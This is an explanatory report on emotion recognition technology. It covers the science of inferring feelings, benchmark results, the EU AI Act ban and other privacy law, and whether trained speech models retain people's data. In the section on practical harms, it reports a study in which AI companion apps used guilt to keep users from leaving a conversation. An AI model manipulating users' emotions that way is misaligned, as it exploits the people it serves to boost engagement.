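| Instructions to an actor | Which emotion the actor was trying to show | People exaggerate and use stereotypes |
| Stimulus | Which film or task the person was given | People react differently to the same thing |
| Outside raters | How the person seems to observers | Raters miss hidden feelings and disagree with one another |
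| Self-report | What the person says they felt | Reports are scarce and depend on memory and vocabulary |

Outside ratings are cheap to collect in large numbers, which is probably one reason Meta's annotators wrote nearly seven times as many emotion descriptions for its conversation videos as the participants did.

*FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 19 public datasets of pulse and skin conductance. Ten were labelled by self-report, eight by stimulus and one by expert annotators. Performance was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The best model trained on stimulus labels scored 0.87 on the expert-labelled dataset but only 0.63 on self-reports. The higher score comes from a single dataset of 38 people in simulated job interviews. The lower score suggests that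 it is easier to detect a stressful task than whether a person feels stressed.

### The dispute over basic emotions

Much emotion recognition software follows the ideas of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who showed photographs of faces to people in different cultures and found that they mostly matched the faces to the same emotions. *From seeing to showing* recounts his proposal that happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise are basic emotions that exist in all cultures. On this view, each basic emotion has a typical facial expression, such as lowered brows, widened eyes and tightened lips for anger, although people may suppress or exaggerate the expression to suit the occasion.

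Ekman's experiments depended partly on giving people a short list of emotions to choose from. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* reports that when researchers asked members of indigenous communities to describe faces in their own words, they found no agreement across cultures about specific emotions. People agreed only on how pleasant and how intense the emotion looked, which is often enough to pick the expected word from a list. These experiments also tested how people label expressions, which may not match what the person making the expression feels. Even if everyone called a scowl angry, people might scowl mostly when they were concentrating.

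*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on whether faces reveal feelings. It requires an expression to be reliable, meaning people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific, meaning they rarely make it otherwise. It cites a meta-analysis that statistically combined 76 studies with 4,487 people in total. On average, people made the predicted face in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Most of the studies could not test specificity because they did not report how often people made the face without feeling the emotion.

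Barrett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the rest of the body. Across hundreds of experiments, researchers have found no pattern of heart, skin or breathing changes that consistently accompanies anger. An angry person's skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same.

In another meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) measured how often an emotion and its full predicted expression occurred together. The average was 0.13, or 0.23 when they also counted partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the feeling and that of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably produce their predicted faces.

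A reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, noting that the association is larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that faces and feelings are connected, but it accounts for only 9% (0.30²) of the variation between people, so it is a poor basis for judging any one person.

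*Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Cowen and Keltner, 2020) provides some of the best evidence that expressions have shared meanings. The researchers used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. One network identified 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting event. Expressions that people associate with awe were more common in videos of fireworks, and those associated with triumph were more common at sporting events. About 70% of these links between expression and context held across 12 world regions. In a second experiment, the researchers identified contexts only from each video's title and description, so the faces could not have influenced that step.

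These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that facial expressions vary arbitrarily from culture to culture. They are much weaker evidence about feelings, because nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. A guest who smiles politely through a dull wedding, for example, would still fit the study's pattern. Cowen and Prasad (2021) explain in *Understanding Contextual Facial Expressions Across the Globe* that the expression network learned from annotators who received no definitions or training, since the aim was to capture how an average person would see each face. In an article republished by Pocket as *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions*, Barrett objects that such software detects movements, not their psychological meaning.

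For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, along with each person's report of what they felt. Several of the researchers work for Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition. They used a model to predict, from viewers' faces, the average feeling that each video evoked. With one viewer's face, the predictions had a correlation with viewers' reports of 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. When the researchers averaged many viewers' faces, the correlations rose to 0.70 and 0.80.

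The single-face figures are low even though two things made the task easier than everyday emotion recognition. The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, after some people in a pilot study said they had held back. The model also only had to predict how people in general felt about a video, not how the particular viewer felt.

The researchers give a formula for how much averaging helps. If one face captures a share v of the informative variation in a country's average expression, the average of N faces captures

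N·v / (1 − v + N·v)

One American face captured 14.5%, so it would take about six American viewers to capture half. One Japanese face captured 3.1%, so it would take about 31 Japanese viewers. A film studio could therefore learn something useful by filming a test audience of 100, but an employer filming one worker could not expect the same accuracy.

### What current systems achieve

*Social Signal Bench* (Ravi, Bargum and colleagues, November 2026) tests models, including some recent general-purpose ones, on ten signals in conversation, such as frustration, stress, interest and hesitation. Most of the researchers work for Interhuman AI, a company that develops systems to recognise such signals. At least three trained raters labelled each clip. A model gets partial credit for choosing a related signal, and labels that raters gave with little confidence count for less.

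On video, the best general-purpose model, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 40.9 out of 100. A much smaller model the researchers trained for the task scored 44.0. Five trained raters who each watched a sample of the clips averaged 38.9. The best models therefore match the reference labels about as well as a single trained person does, although those labels pool the judgments of raters who had also seen the surrounding conversation.

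This is a real achievement, but the human score shows how uncertain the labels are. Individual raters marked a signal more than half the time when a video clip had none according to the reference. Agreement between raters was only 0.25 for stress and 0.19 for interest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ravi and colleagues themselves note that a high score shows agreement with human judgments, not necessarily access to a speaker's emotions.

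Tests on voices mostly use listeners' labels too. *Audio System One Model* (October 2026) reports an F1 of 0.38 on MSP-Podcast, where models near chance scored about 0.1. General-purpose audio models did worse, and their stated probabilities were further from the listeners' votes than one fixed answer for every clip would have been. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) reports 0.44 in a competition on the same dataset, using a system that combined the sound of the speech with a transcript.

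El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether models trained on listeners' labels can predict the emotions speakers report. They trained one model on podcast audio and applied it to unscripted monologues. Its predictions of arousal had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.48 with observers' ratings but only 0.03 with the speakers' own. Valence was easier to predict, and the best models for it used transcripts rather than audio. Their CCC was about 0.6 with observers' ratings and about 0.3 with speakers' ratings.

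The results were much better for passages in which the speaker discussed something personally important. For these, a language model's predictions of valence reached a CCC of 0.8 with the speaker's report. However, the same model had selected the passages, and it may have favoured those in which the words alone made the emotion obvious, as when someone says that their father has just died.

Results for body signals depend heavily on the dataset. In Singh and colleagues' comparison, the best F1 for telling high arousal from low ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Kunc and colleagues ran a harder test outside the laboratory. Participants wore smartwatches for four weeks, and an app asked them at various moments whether they had recently felt an intense emotion. They trained a network on pulse recordings and tested it on 24 people who were not in the training data and had given 3,066 usable answers.

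The network detected movement from a watch's pulse data with an F1 of 0.88, but it did no better than random guessing at detecting intense emotion. Training only on weeks of a person's own earlier answers raised the F1 for emotion to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for guessing, so the watch was still far from being able to read emotions. The test may have been unusually difficult because an earlier detector chose many of the moments to ask about, so some of the "no" answers came from moments that already looked intense. The test also used only ten seconds of pulse data at a time.

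The table sets these results beside what each was scored against. The scales differ, so the scores are not comparable between tests.

| Test | Scored against | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social signals in video (Ravi and colleagues) | Trained raters | 40.9 of 100 | 38.9 for individual raters |
| Emotion in podcasts (*Audio System One Model*) | Listeners' votes | F1 0.38 | About 0.1 by chance |
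| Arousal from voice (El-Tawil and colleagues) | Observers | CCC 0.48 | 0 if unrelated |
| The same | Speakers' own reports | CCC 0.03 | 0 if unrelated |
| Intense emotion from pulse, new wearer (Kunc and colleagues) | Wearers' own reports | F1 0.45–0.48 | 0.46 by guessing |
| The same, trained on the wearer's own data | Wearers' own reports | F1 0.53–0.54 | 0.49 by guessing |

### Cultures, skin tones and disabilities

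Average scores can hide large differences between groups. Cowen and colleagues found that participants in Japan showed many emotions, including joy and disgust, much less intensely than those in North America and Europe. A model trained on American faces therefore did worse on Japanese ones, and vice versa. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity removed most of the gap, but software can make that adjustment only if it has information about which country's habits a person follows. The Japanese sample had just 61 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

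The annotators' culture also matters. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* notes that people read the faces of their own cultural group more accurately. In Cowen and colleagues' study, English speakers in India labelled the faces used to train the expression network, and their judgments may differ from those of Polish or Japanese viewers.

In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue compared two commercial systems on photographs of professional basketball players. One system rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled to the same degree, and the other rated them as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Both systems are now old, and Cowen and Prasad report that Google's later network performed consistently across the demographic groups in their test data. But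 that test used human labels as the standard, so it could miss a bias the annotators shared.

Darker skin absorbs more of the light a smartwatch uses to measure pulse, which can make the readings less accurate. Kunc and colleagues excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because their signals were too poor.

Disabilities can change how feelings relate to facial expressions. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a cheerful person may look blank. Rebecca Brewer and colleagues found in *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?* (2016) that observers recognised autistic people's posed expressions less accurately than those of non-autistic people. In American Sign Language, signers lower their eyebrows to mark questions such as "who" and "why", and the same movement is part of the expression assumed to show anger.

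Kunc and colleagues excluded people with heart disease or mental health conditions from their study because illness and medication can alter the pulse and emotional reactions. They advise people with these conditions not to use systems trained on healthy participants, yet the emotion recognition industry often presents mental health as the main benefit of its products.

### A detector for a rare emotion

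Even a detector that is right about most people can be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose software for a call centre catches 80% of angry moments and wrongly flags 10% of all other moments, and that callers are angry in 5% of moments. In 1,000 moments, 50 are angry and the software catches 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 moments that are not angry. The share of alarms that are right is

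(0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

The result depends heavily on how common anger is (its base rate). The table shows the same detector's results at different base rates.

| Share of moments that are angry | Correct alarms per 1,000 moments | False alarms per 1,000 moments | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 9%, as in MSP-Podcast | 72 | 91 | 44% |
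| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% |

A developer who tests the software on equal numbers of angry and calm clips could truthfully report that 89% of its alarms were right, even though most of its alarms in the call centre would be wrong. Overall accuracy is misleading too. If anger is present in 5% of moments, the software classifies 89.5% of all moments correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would be right 95% of the time.

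The developer could set a stricter threshold, as with face recognition. Suppose the software then flagged only 2% of calm moments but caught only half of the angry ones. About 57% of its alarms would be right, but out of every 1,000 moments, it would miss 25 angry ones instead of 10.

All these figures hold only if the developer measured the error rates against what callers actually felt. If it used annotators' labels instead, a "correct" alarm would mean only that an annotator would have called the person angry, and some of those people, like Priya, would only be concentrating.

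## Harms of emotion inference and the rules against it

If Priya's employer believes its software and warns her about her temper, she is in trouble for a feeling she never had. A more accurate system would have prevented that warning, but it would also have revealed to her employer when she really was angry and chose to hide it.

Critics of emotion recognition turn this into a dilemma:

1. If a system often misreads people, whoever relies on it will misjudge them.
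2. If a system reads people well, they lose control over what they reveal.
3. Emotion recognition therefore harms people whether or not it works.

Recital 44 of the EU's AI Act calls emotion recognition unreliable and intrusive. *Forbudt brug af AI*, a leaflet from Denmark's digital government agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, warns that AI cannot reliably infer feelings and that using it for this at work or school can lead to surveillance and discrimination.

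Misreading someone's emotions does harm only if somebody acts on the misreading. An employer makes decisions about individual employees, whereas a film studio that averages its test viewers' facial expressions decides nothing about any one viewer. The employer might promise that a manager will review every alert from the system, but the manager can't see what the employee felt either and would have to ask.

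The claim about control is less general than it seems. People read one another's faces all day, and a colleague who notices Priya frown in a meeting does her no wrong. Software can monitor her continuously, keep a record and send it to people who weren't there. Those features matter because of who gets the result. If Priya buys a device that shows only her how tense she is, she gives up very little control.

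A mediocre emotion inference system can misjudge some workers and reveal what others feel, and improving its accuracy mostly replaces the first harm with the second. This is therefore a persuasive argument against its use by employers, schools and others on people who cannot easily refuse, but a weak one against tools whose users control the results.

### What goes wrong in practice

Software can make wrong decisions about people without anyone noticing. In 2021 the journalists Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann tested job interview software for *MIT Technology Review*. Schellmann answered an English interview by reading aloud a German Wikipedia article. MyInterview transcribed this as English gibberish but still rated her a 73% match for the job. An employer who saw only the score would have had no reason to doubt it. A psychologist working with the company explained that the software had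 drawn personality traits from her intonation. This was a test of personality inference rather than emotion inference, and one test cannot show how common such failures are.

Emotion inference can be intrusive even when it is accurate, because a customer who rings a bank about a loan has not agreed to have her mood assessed. Hungary's Budapest Bank used software to analyse the emotions in recorded customer service calls, and used the results to choose which customers to ring back. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, partly because it had not properly told customers about the analysis. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* recounts that the authority also ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and required a separate balancing of interests for employees because of their subordinate position.

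Monitoring can also push people to fake emotions. In 2021 the *Financial Times* reported that a Chinese subsidiary of Canon had installed cameras that let employees in only if they smiled. *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), an interview study of 15 US workers by Kat Roemmich, Florian Schaub and Nazanin Andalibi, found that workers subject to emotion recognition might display the emotions an employer wants in order to keep their real ones private. The sample is small, but the finding suggests that monitoring could make the data it collects less accurate.

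Manipulation has been easiest to document where companies analyze text. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document in which the company told an advertiser how it could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook denied offering tools to target people by their emotional state. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six AI companion apps. In more than a third, the app tried to keep the user talking, for example by making them feel guilty. In the study's experiments, such tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The apps needed only a typed goodbye to use these tactics. An app that detected loneliness in a user's voice might time them better, but the study did not test that.

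### Uses that are easier to defend

Drowsiness warnings for drivers are probably the best case for inferring people's states from their bodies. Sleepiness has physical signs, such as closing eyes, and a warning may save lives, while a false alarm is only an unnecessary beep. EU rules have required these warnings in all new cars since July 2024, though some systems monitor steering instead of the face. The rules also forbid giving the data to third parties and require its immediate deletion.

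Similar technology looks much worse when the driver's employer receives the results. In 2021 Motherboard reported complaints from Amazon delivery drivers that cameras in their vans flagged them as distracted when they looked at a side mirror. Those alerts counted towards scores that affected their bonuses. In *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, Marassi (2025) describes a headband that detects brief lapses into sleep from brain waves and alerts the worker immediately. She warns that monitoring workers for safety can easily become monitoring their productivity.

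Some patients in clinical care cannot report how they feel. PainChek, an Australian app, analyses the faces of people with dementia for signs of pain and combines the result with a carer's checklist. Without such a tool, carers often have to guess, so even an imperfect one can help if its makers have tested it on people with dementia.

Some people also want help reading others' emotions. Catalin Voss and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with 71 autistic children, some of whom used smart glasses that named the expressions on relatives' faces. The children with the glasses improved more on a measure of social skills than those who received only their usual care. Parents rated the children and knew which ones had the glasses, which may have inflated the effect. The child's family chose the glasses, but the software analyses other people's faces. Relatives can agree to this, but if a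 child wore the glasses at school, the software would also analyse classmates who had no part in the decision.

### Agreeing to a recording but not to the inference

A participant in Meta's conversation videos could agree to be filmed recalling an unfair criticism without agreeing to let software estimate her mood in each frame.

Emotion inference adds a new claim about the participant, which she may never see. If the claim is wrong, the error is stored with her face in every copy of the dataset. Even a correct claim may expose something she deliberately left out of her account. A later researcher can cause these harms by running a depression classifier on the old videos, without recording anything new.

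A developer can argue that it uses the labels to train a model, not to judge the participants. This is a good defense if the developer keeps the labels private and deletes them after training, but a much weaker one if the developer publishes them with the videos. A better consent form would ask separately about emotion, health and relationships. It would also let participants see and correct their own labels, which would make the labels more accurate.

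The GDPR protects emotion data unevenly. Article 9 does not list emotions among its special categories, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the Hungarian authority treated the emotions in Budapest Bank's calls as ordinary personal data. A label of "depressed" would count as health data, while a label of "sad" might not, even if the same software computed both from the same voice.

### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

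Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned some emotion recognition since February 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left its wording alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* break the ban into four conditions, all of which must be met:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
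2. The system infers a person's emotions.
3. This happens in the area of a workplace or an educational institution.
4. The system is not intended for medical or safety reasons.

The Commission reads the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, based on the Act's definition of emotion recognition, although the ban's own text does not mention biometric data. On this reading, the ban covers software that judges a worker's mood from her typing rhythm but not from the wording of her emails. The Commission also reads the Act's definition of biometric data broadly, so heartbeats and brain activity count even if they cannot identify anyone. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that this broad reading disregards recital 14's reference to the GDPR.

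The ban may also cover intentions, such as a plan to resign that software supposedly detects in an employee's face, but this is less certain. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority say the ban covers intentions. A court could disagree, because Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes both emotions and intentions.

The Commission distinguishes detecting an expression from inferring an emotion. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that labels a newsreader as happy, or a shop assistant who isn't smiling as annoyed with customers, is inferring an emotion. Marassi reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, has warned that suppliers could exploit this distinction by describing their products as only detecting expressions.

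The distinction between detecting a smile and inferring happiness makes sense as a response to bad science, because only the smile is visible. But it does little about the pressure to display emotions. A door like Canon's, which opens only for a smile, might escape the ban because it doesn't infer feelings, yet it forces employees to look cheerful. They would have to rely on data protection or employment law.

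The exceptions are narrow. In the Commission's view, therapeutic uses require an approved medical device, and an employer cannot use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among staff. The safety exception covers protecting life and health, not preventing theft. An employer could measure stress in someone who handles dangerous chemicals, if no less intrusive method would work, but could not reuse the results to assess performance. Pain and fatigue fall outside the ban because the Act treats them as physical states. Stress is harder to classify because it has physical and mental symptoms, but Marassi infers from the guidelines that the Commission treats it as an emotion.

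### A call centre, a classroom and a paid study

The Commission says a call centre may use emotion recognition on customers' voices, for instance to help staff cope with angry callers, but not on employees' voices. A recording usually contains both, so the company has to separate them. It may analyse an employee's voice for coaching only if the results never reach human resources and cannot affect promotion or anything else about the job.

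A system that analyzes only customers' voices can still be used to evaluate staff. If a manager ranks employees by how angry their callers sound, the ban probably does not apply, because the software has not inferred the employees' own emotions. The rankings would still be based on unreliable readings, and employees who handle complaints would rank lowest.

A school may not use software to infer whether pupils are interested or attentive in the classroom. It may track their eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, unless the system also infers anxiety. A teenager may choose to use a language app at home that infers her emotions, but her school may not require her to use it. The Commission allows emotion recognition in role-play, such as training for actors, if the results cannot affect anyone's marks.

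The paid study is harder to classify. Suppose a company pays Leila to watch 50 videos in front of her webcam and write down how each made her feel, then trains a model on her recordings. The ban doesn't cover asking her how she felt, because that isn't an AI inference. It probably doesn't cover the training either, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research and development before a system reaches the market or enters service.

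Suppose the company saves money by running an existing emotion recognition product on Leila's recordings to produce the labels. She probably counts as being in a workplace, because the Commission's definition includes contractors, volunteers and virtual spaces. Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for labelling lawfully acquired datasets, unlike the Act's ban on sorting people by race, religion and similar traits from biometric data. The company could argue that the research exclusion applies because the labelling is part of developing its own model. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission counts some in-house development as putting a system into service, which makes the boundary of the exclusion unclear.

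The sensible test is whether the inference affects how the company treats Leila. The ban exists because workers have little power to refuse. A label that never influences her pay or future work resembles the coaching the Commission permits. But if the company rejects her recordings or stops hiring her because the software labels her as bored, it is using emotion recognition to manage a worker, and calling the project research should not excuse it.

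### Systems outside the ban

Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover is usually high-risk, though the resulting duties do not begin until December 2027. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give several examples, including call centre software that infers customers' emotions, cameras that detect aggression in a concert crowd, and games research that measures players' frustration. A smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the results. This rule is stricter than the dilemma argument would justify, but the wearer can still buy the watch, and its maker will have to meet standards on data and accuracy.

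A companion app could also be high-risk if it infers emotions from voice or video calls. The typed farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied would not count as emotion recognition. Article 5 also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has also required organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. They must do so no later than the first exposure, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. McCann FitzGerald's *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on Transparency Obligations* adds that the duty covers analysis of old recordings as well as live use. A company that runs an emotion detector over last year's calls may therefore have to contact the callers. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover,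 according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). The duty does not cover people whose recordings were used only to train the detector.

### Has anyone enforced the ban?

Several websites report penalties under the AI Act that no official source confirms. For example, *EU AI Act Enforcement Impacts*, a compliance advice page, claims that the EU's AI Office issued cease-and-desist notices in January 2026 over workplace emotion recognition.

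The claim conflicts with the official record. In May 2026 the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) stated that the rules for enforcing the prohibitions would apply only from 2 August and that countries were still choosing their authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum said the enforcement powers began in August 2025, but a year after the bans took effect it knew of no action under any of them. The AI Office would also be unlikely to enforce them. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, it handles systems built by the same company as the underlying general-purpose model and systems within very large platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most others.

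In September 2026, Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections of prohibited AI practices. The agency supervises five of the Act's prohibitions, according to its *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, so the inspections may not have concerned emotion inference. As of early December 2026, no official source confirms a fine under Article 5(1)(f). Budapest Bank's penalty under the GDPR remains the clearest European precedent.

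### Feelings and brain data in US law

No federal law in the United States bans emotion recognition at work or school. BIPA, an Illinois law, protects a specific list of biometric identifiers, so it does not cover an employer that infers stress from skin conductance unless the software also collects one of them. Another Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, requires employers to explain their use of AI to applicants and get their consent before using it to evaluate a video interview.

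At least four states have extended their privacy laws to neural data, meaning measurements of the nervous system. They define neural data differently, in ways that matter for emotion inference.

| State and year in force | Nervous system activity covered | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data used, or intended, to identify someone |
| California, 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
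| Montana, 2025 | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as breathing rate and pupil dilation |
| Connecticut, 2026 | Brain and spinal cord only | Excludes signals from other nerves |

Data from a headband that estimates mood from EEG without identifying the wearer would probably fall outside Colorado's definition of neural data but within the other three. Skin conductance is harder to classify because nerves outside the brain and spinal cord control sweating. California's definition might include it, but Connecticut's does not. None of the four definitions covers a mood inferred from a video of someone's face.

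Colorado, Montana and Connecticut generally require consent before a company processes the data their laws cover, while California lets people tell a company to limit its use of their neural data. A developer in California may therefore be able to train on the recordings of anyone who doesn't make that request.

These laws base their protection on the sensor a company used, which is a poor guide to the harm. An employer who learns that an employee is angry intrudes just as much whether the evidence came from a brain recording or a facial expression. Legislators may have expected brain recordings to become far more revealing than faces, which would justify acting early, but cameras and microphones are already widely used.

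UNESCO adopted a broader text, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, in November 2025. It covers neural data, and also other measurements, such as eye movements, when they are used to infer a mental state. It calls for explicit consent, advises against using neurotechnology on children for non-medical purposes, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity or build profiles of their staff. The recommendation is not binding, so workers and research participants can rely on it only where a national legislature has made it law.

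## Withdrawal and deletion once a model has been trained

Suppose an audiobook narrator let a company train a speech model on 30 of her recordings and now wants to withdraw her consent. The company can delete the files in minutes, but finding out what the model retains from them is much harder, because training spreads the effect of each recording across millions or billions of weights and leaves no record of which recording changed which weight.

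The model could retain something of Maria in three ways, and a remedy for one may not fix the other two. It may have memorised a recording, in which case someone can extract a near-copy. It may be able to imitate or recognise her voice. Or her recordings, along with thousands of other people's, may only have shifted the weights slightly, in a way that nobody could trace to her.

### Memorised recordings and fainter traces

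The clearest evidence of memorisation comes from image generators. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues trained 16 small generators, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures. They generated about 1.05 million images and found copies of 1,280 training pictures, according to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026). That is under 3% of the set, and they needed the training pictures to recognise the copies.

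Carlini and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion, a large public image generator, using the captions of pictures that appeared many times in its training data. They generated 175 million images and found 109 near-copies. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, notes that the extracted images included portraits and that removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. A celebrity whose portrait appears on hundreds of websites is therefore at greater risk of having their picture reproduced than someone whose holiday picture a developer scraped once.

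Most tests look for subtler evidence than a copy. A membership inference test tries to determine whether a particular recording, or any recording of a particular person, was in the training data. Researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen member of the training data higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

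In *Hearing the Whispers*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three text-to-speech models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on a few thousand recordings from fewer than 50 speakers. They gave each model a person's recording and its transcript, and had it produce the same words in the same voice. They compared speaker embeddings of the original and the imitation. The models imitated people from the fine-tuning data slightly more faithfully than other people, and the difference was enough to tell the two groups apart. The AUC for detecting a speaker ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1. In one setting, with seven to nine recordings of each person, the test detected about 95% of the speakers in the data and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. Detecting a particular recording was harder, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90.

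*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether attacks could identify the recordings used to train two large models that take in audio and produce text. On LibriSpeech, a popular collection of audiobook recordings, the AUC for one model was 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier that never used the model reached 0.998, because LibriSpeech's training and test recordings sound different. On two datasets without such differences, the AUC fell to between 0.49 and 0.52.

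Cai and colleagues drew members and outsiders at random from the same collections, so this flaw probably does not explain their results. A more likely explanation is that a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand recordings has far more opportunity to retain each one than a model trained on a huge collection once or a few times. A model that outputs speech also has to capture how people sound. Maria should therefore be much easier to detect in a model fine-tuned on a small cast of narrators than in a large general one. But Dong and colleagues tested only for individual recordings, so a large model might still retain a trace of someone who supplied hours of speech.

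### Do a speech model's parameters contain voiceprints?

The Illinois journalists and narrators suing Google claim, through the law firm Loevy & Loevy, that their voiceprints are "encoded in the parameters" of the company's voice models. On this view, "the biometric data and the product are the same thing". Yelovets reports in *When a voice becomes data* that the allegations in all nine related suits were still unproven in October 2026.

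A model that can imitate Maria doesn't necessarily contain her voiceprint. The best evidence for this comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They trained a voice-cloning model, which imitates people from a short sample, on 50,000 hours of English recordings. They then trained a new model from scratch, leaving out ten speakers with about 20 minutes of speech each. They also tried targeted unlearning, training the original model to respond to samples of those ten voices with random other voices. The table shows how similar the models' imitations were to the real speakers, measured by comparing embeddings.

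| Model | The ten speakers | People never in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |
| Targeted unlearning | 0.169 | 0.631 |

Leaving the ten speakers out of training lowered the similarity by only 3%, so nearly all of the model's ability to imitate them came from its general skill and the sample the user supplied. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, report similar figures for another speech model. It scored 0.657 for speakers in its training data and 0.668 for others, though the two groups came from different datasets.

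A successful imitation is therefore poor evidence that the weights contain a voiceprint. The membership tests support the weaker claim that fine-tuning on a small group leaves traces of its speakers. When Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only one system's language model, which predicts sound tokens, the AUC for detecting speakers fell from 0.98 to 0.73. Most of the trace came from the part that turns tokens into sound. The plaintiffs' theory concerns the token-predicting part, which held less information about speakers in this experiment, although Google's systems may behave differently.

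Detecting that a person's recordings were in the training data also falls short of finding a voiceprint, because the tester has to supply the voice. To confirm the plaintiffs' claim, someone would have to recover a voice or an embedding from the model without giving it a sample of that person's voice. For Carol Marin, for example, the result would have to match her voice much better than it matched other people's, and better than anything recovered from a model trained without her recordings. There would be strong evidence against the claim if models trained with and without her recordings imitated her equally well, and if testers with full access to the weights could not tell the models apart. Even then, a better attack might succeed later.

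Google could run this comparison on a small scale, but the plaintiffs cannot, because they have no model trained without Marin's data. Without such a model, an outsider cannot reliably work out how often a test would flag Marin by mistake.

Google appears to store something like a voiceprint elsewhere. The plaintiffs quote its documentation for a custom voice product, which describes a "voice cloning key" as "a text-string representation of your voice data". This key could well count as a voiceprint if it can identify the customer. But it also suggests that a cloned voice's identity comes from the key, not the model's weights, which weakens the larger claim. Present evidence makes that claim plausible for a model fine-tuned on a few voices but doesn't support it for a large general model.

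### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR applies to a trained model only if the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued at the Irish regulator's request, that trained models are not always anonymous. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and someone may be able to extract it even though it looks nothing like the original recordings.

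Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if both of these are very unlikely for every person in the training data:

1. Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
2. Someone obtains it, deliberately or by accident, by querying the model.

When judging whether a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it. A model that anyone can download therefore has to withstand more attacks than a model that only a company's employees can reach. Withstanding known attacks is not evidence that a model would withstand others. If a regulator cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the model is anonymous, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

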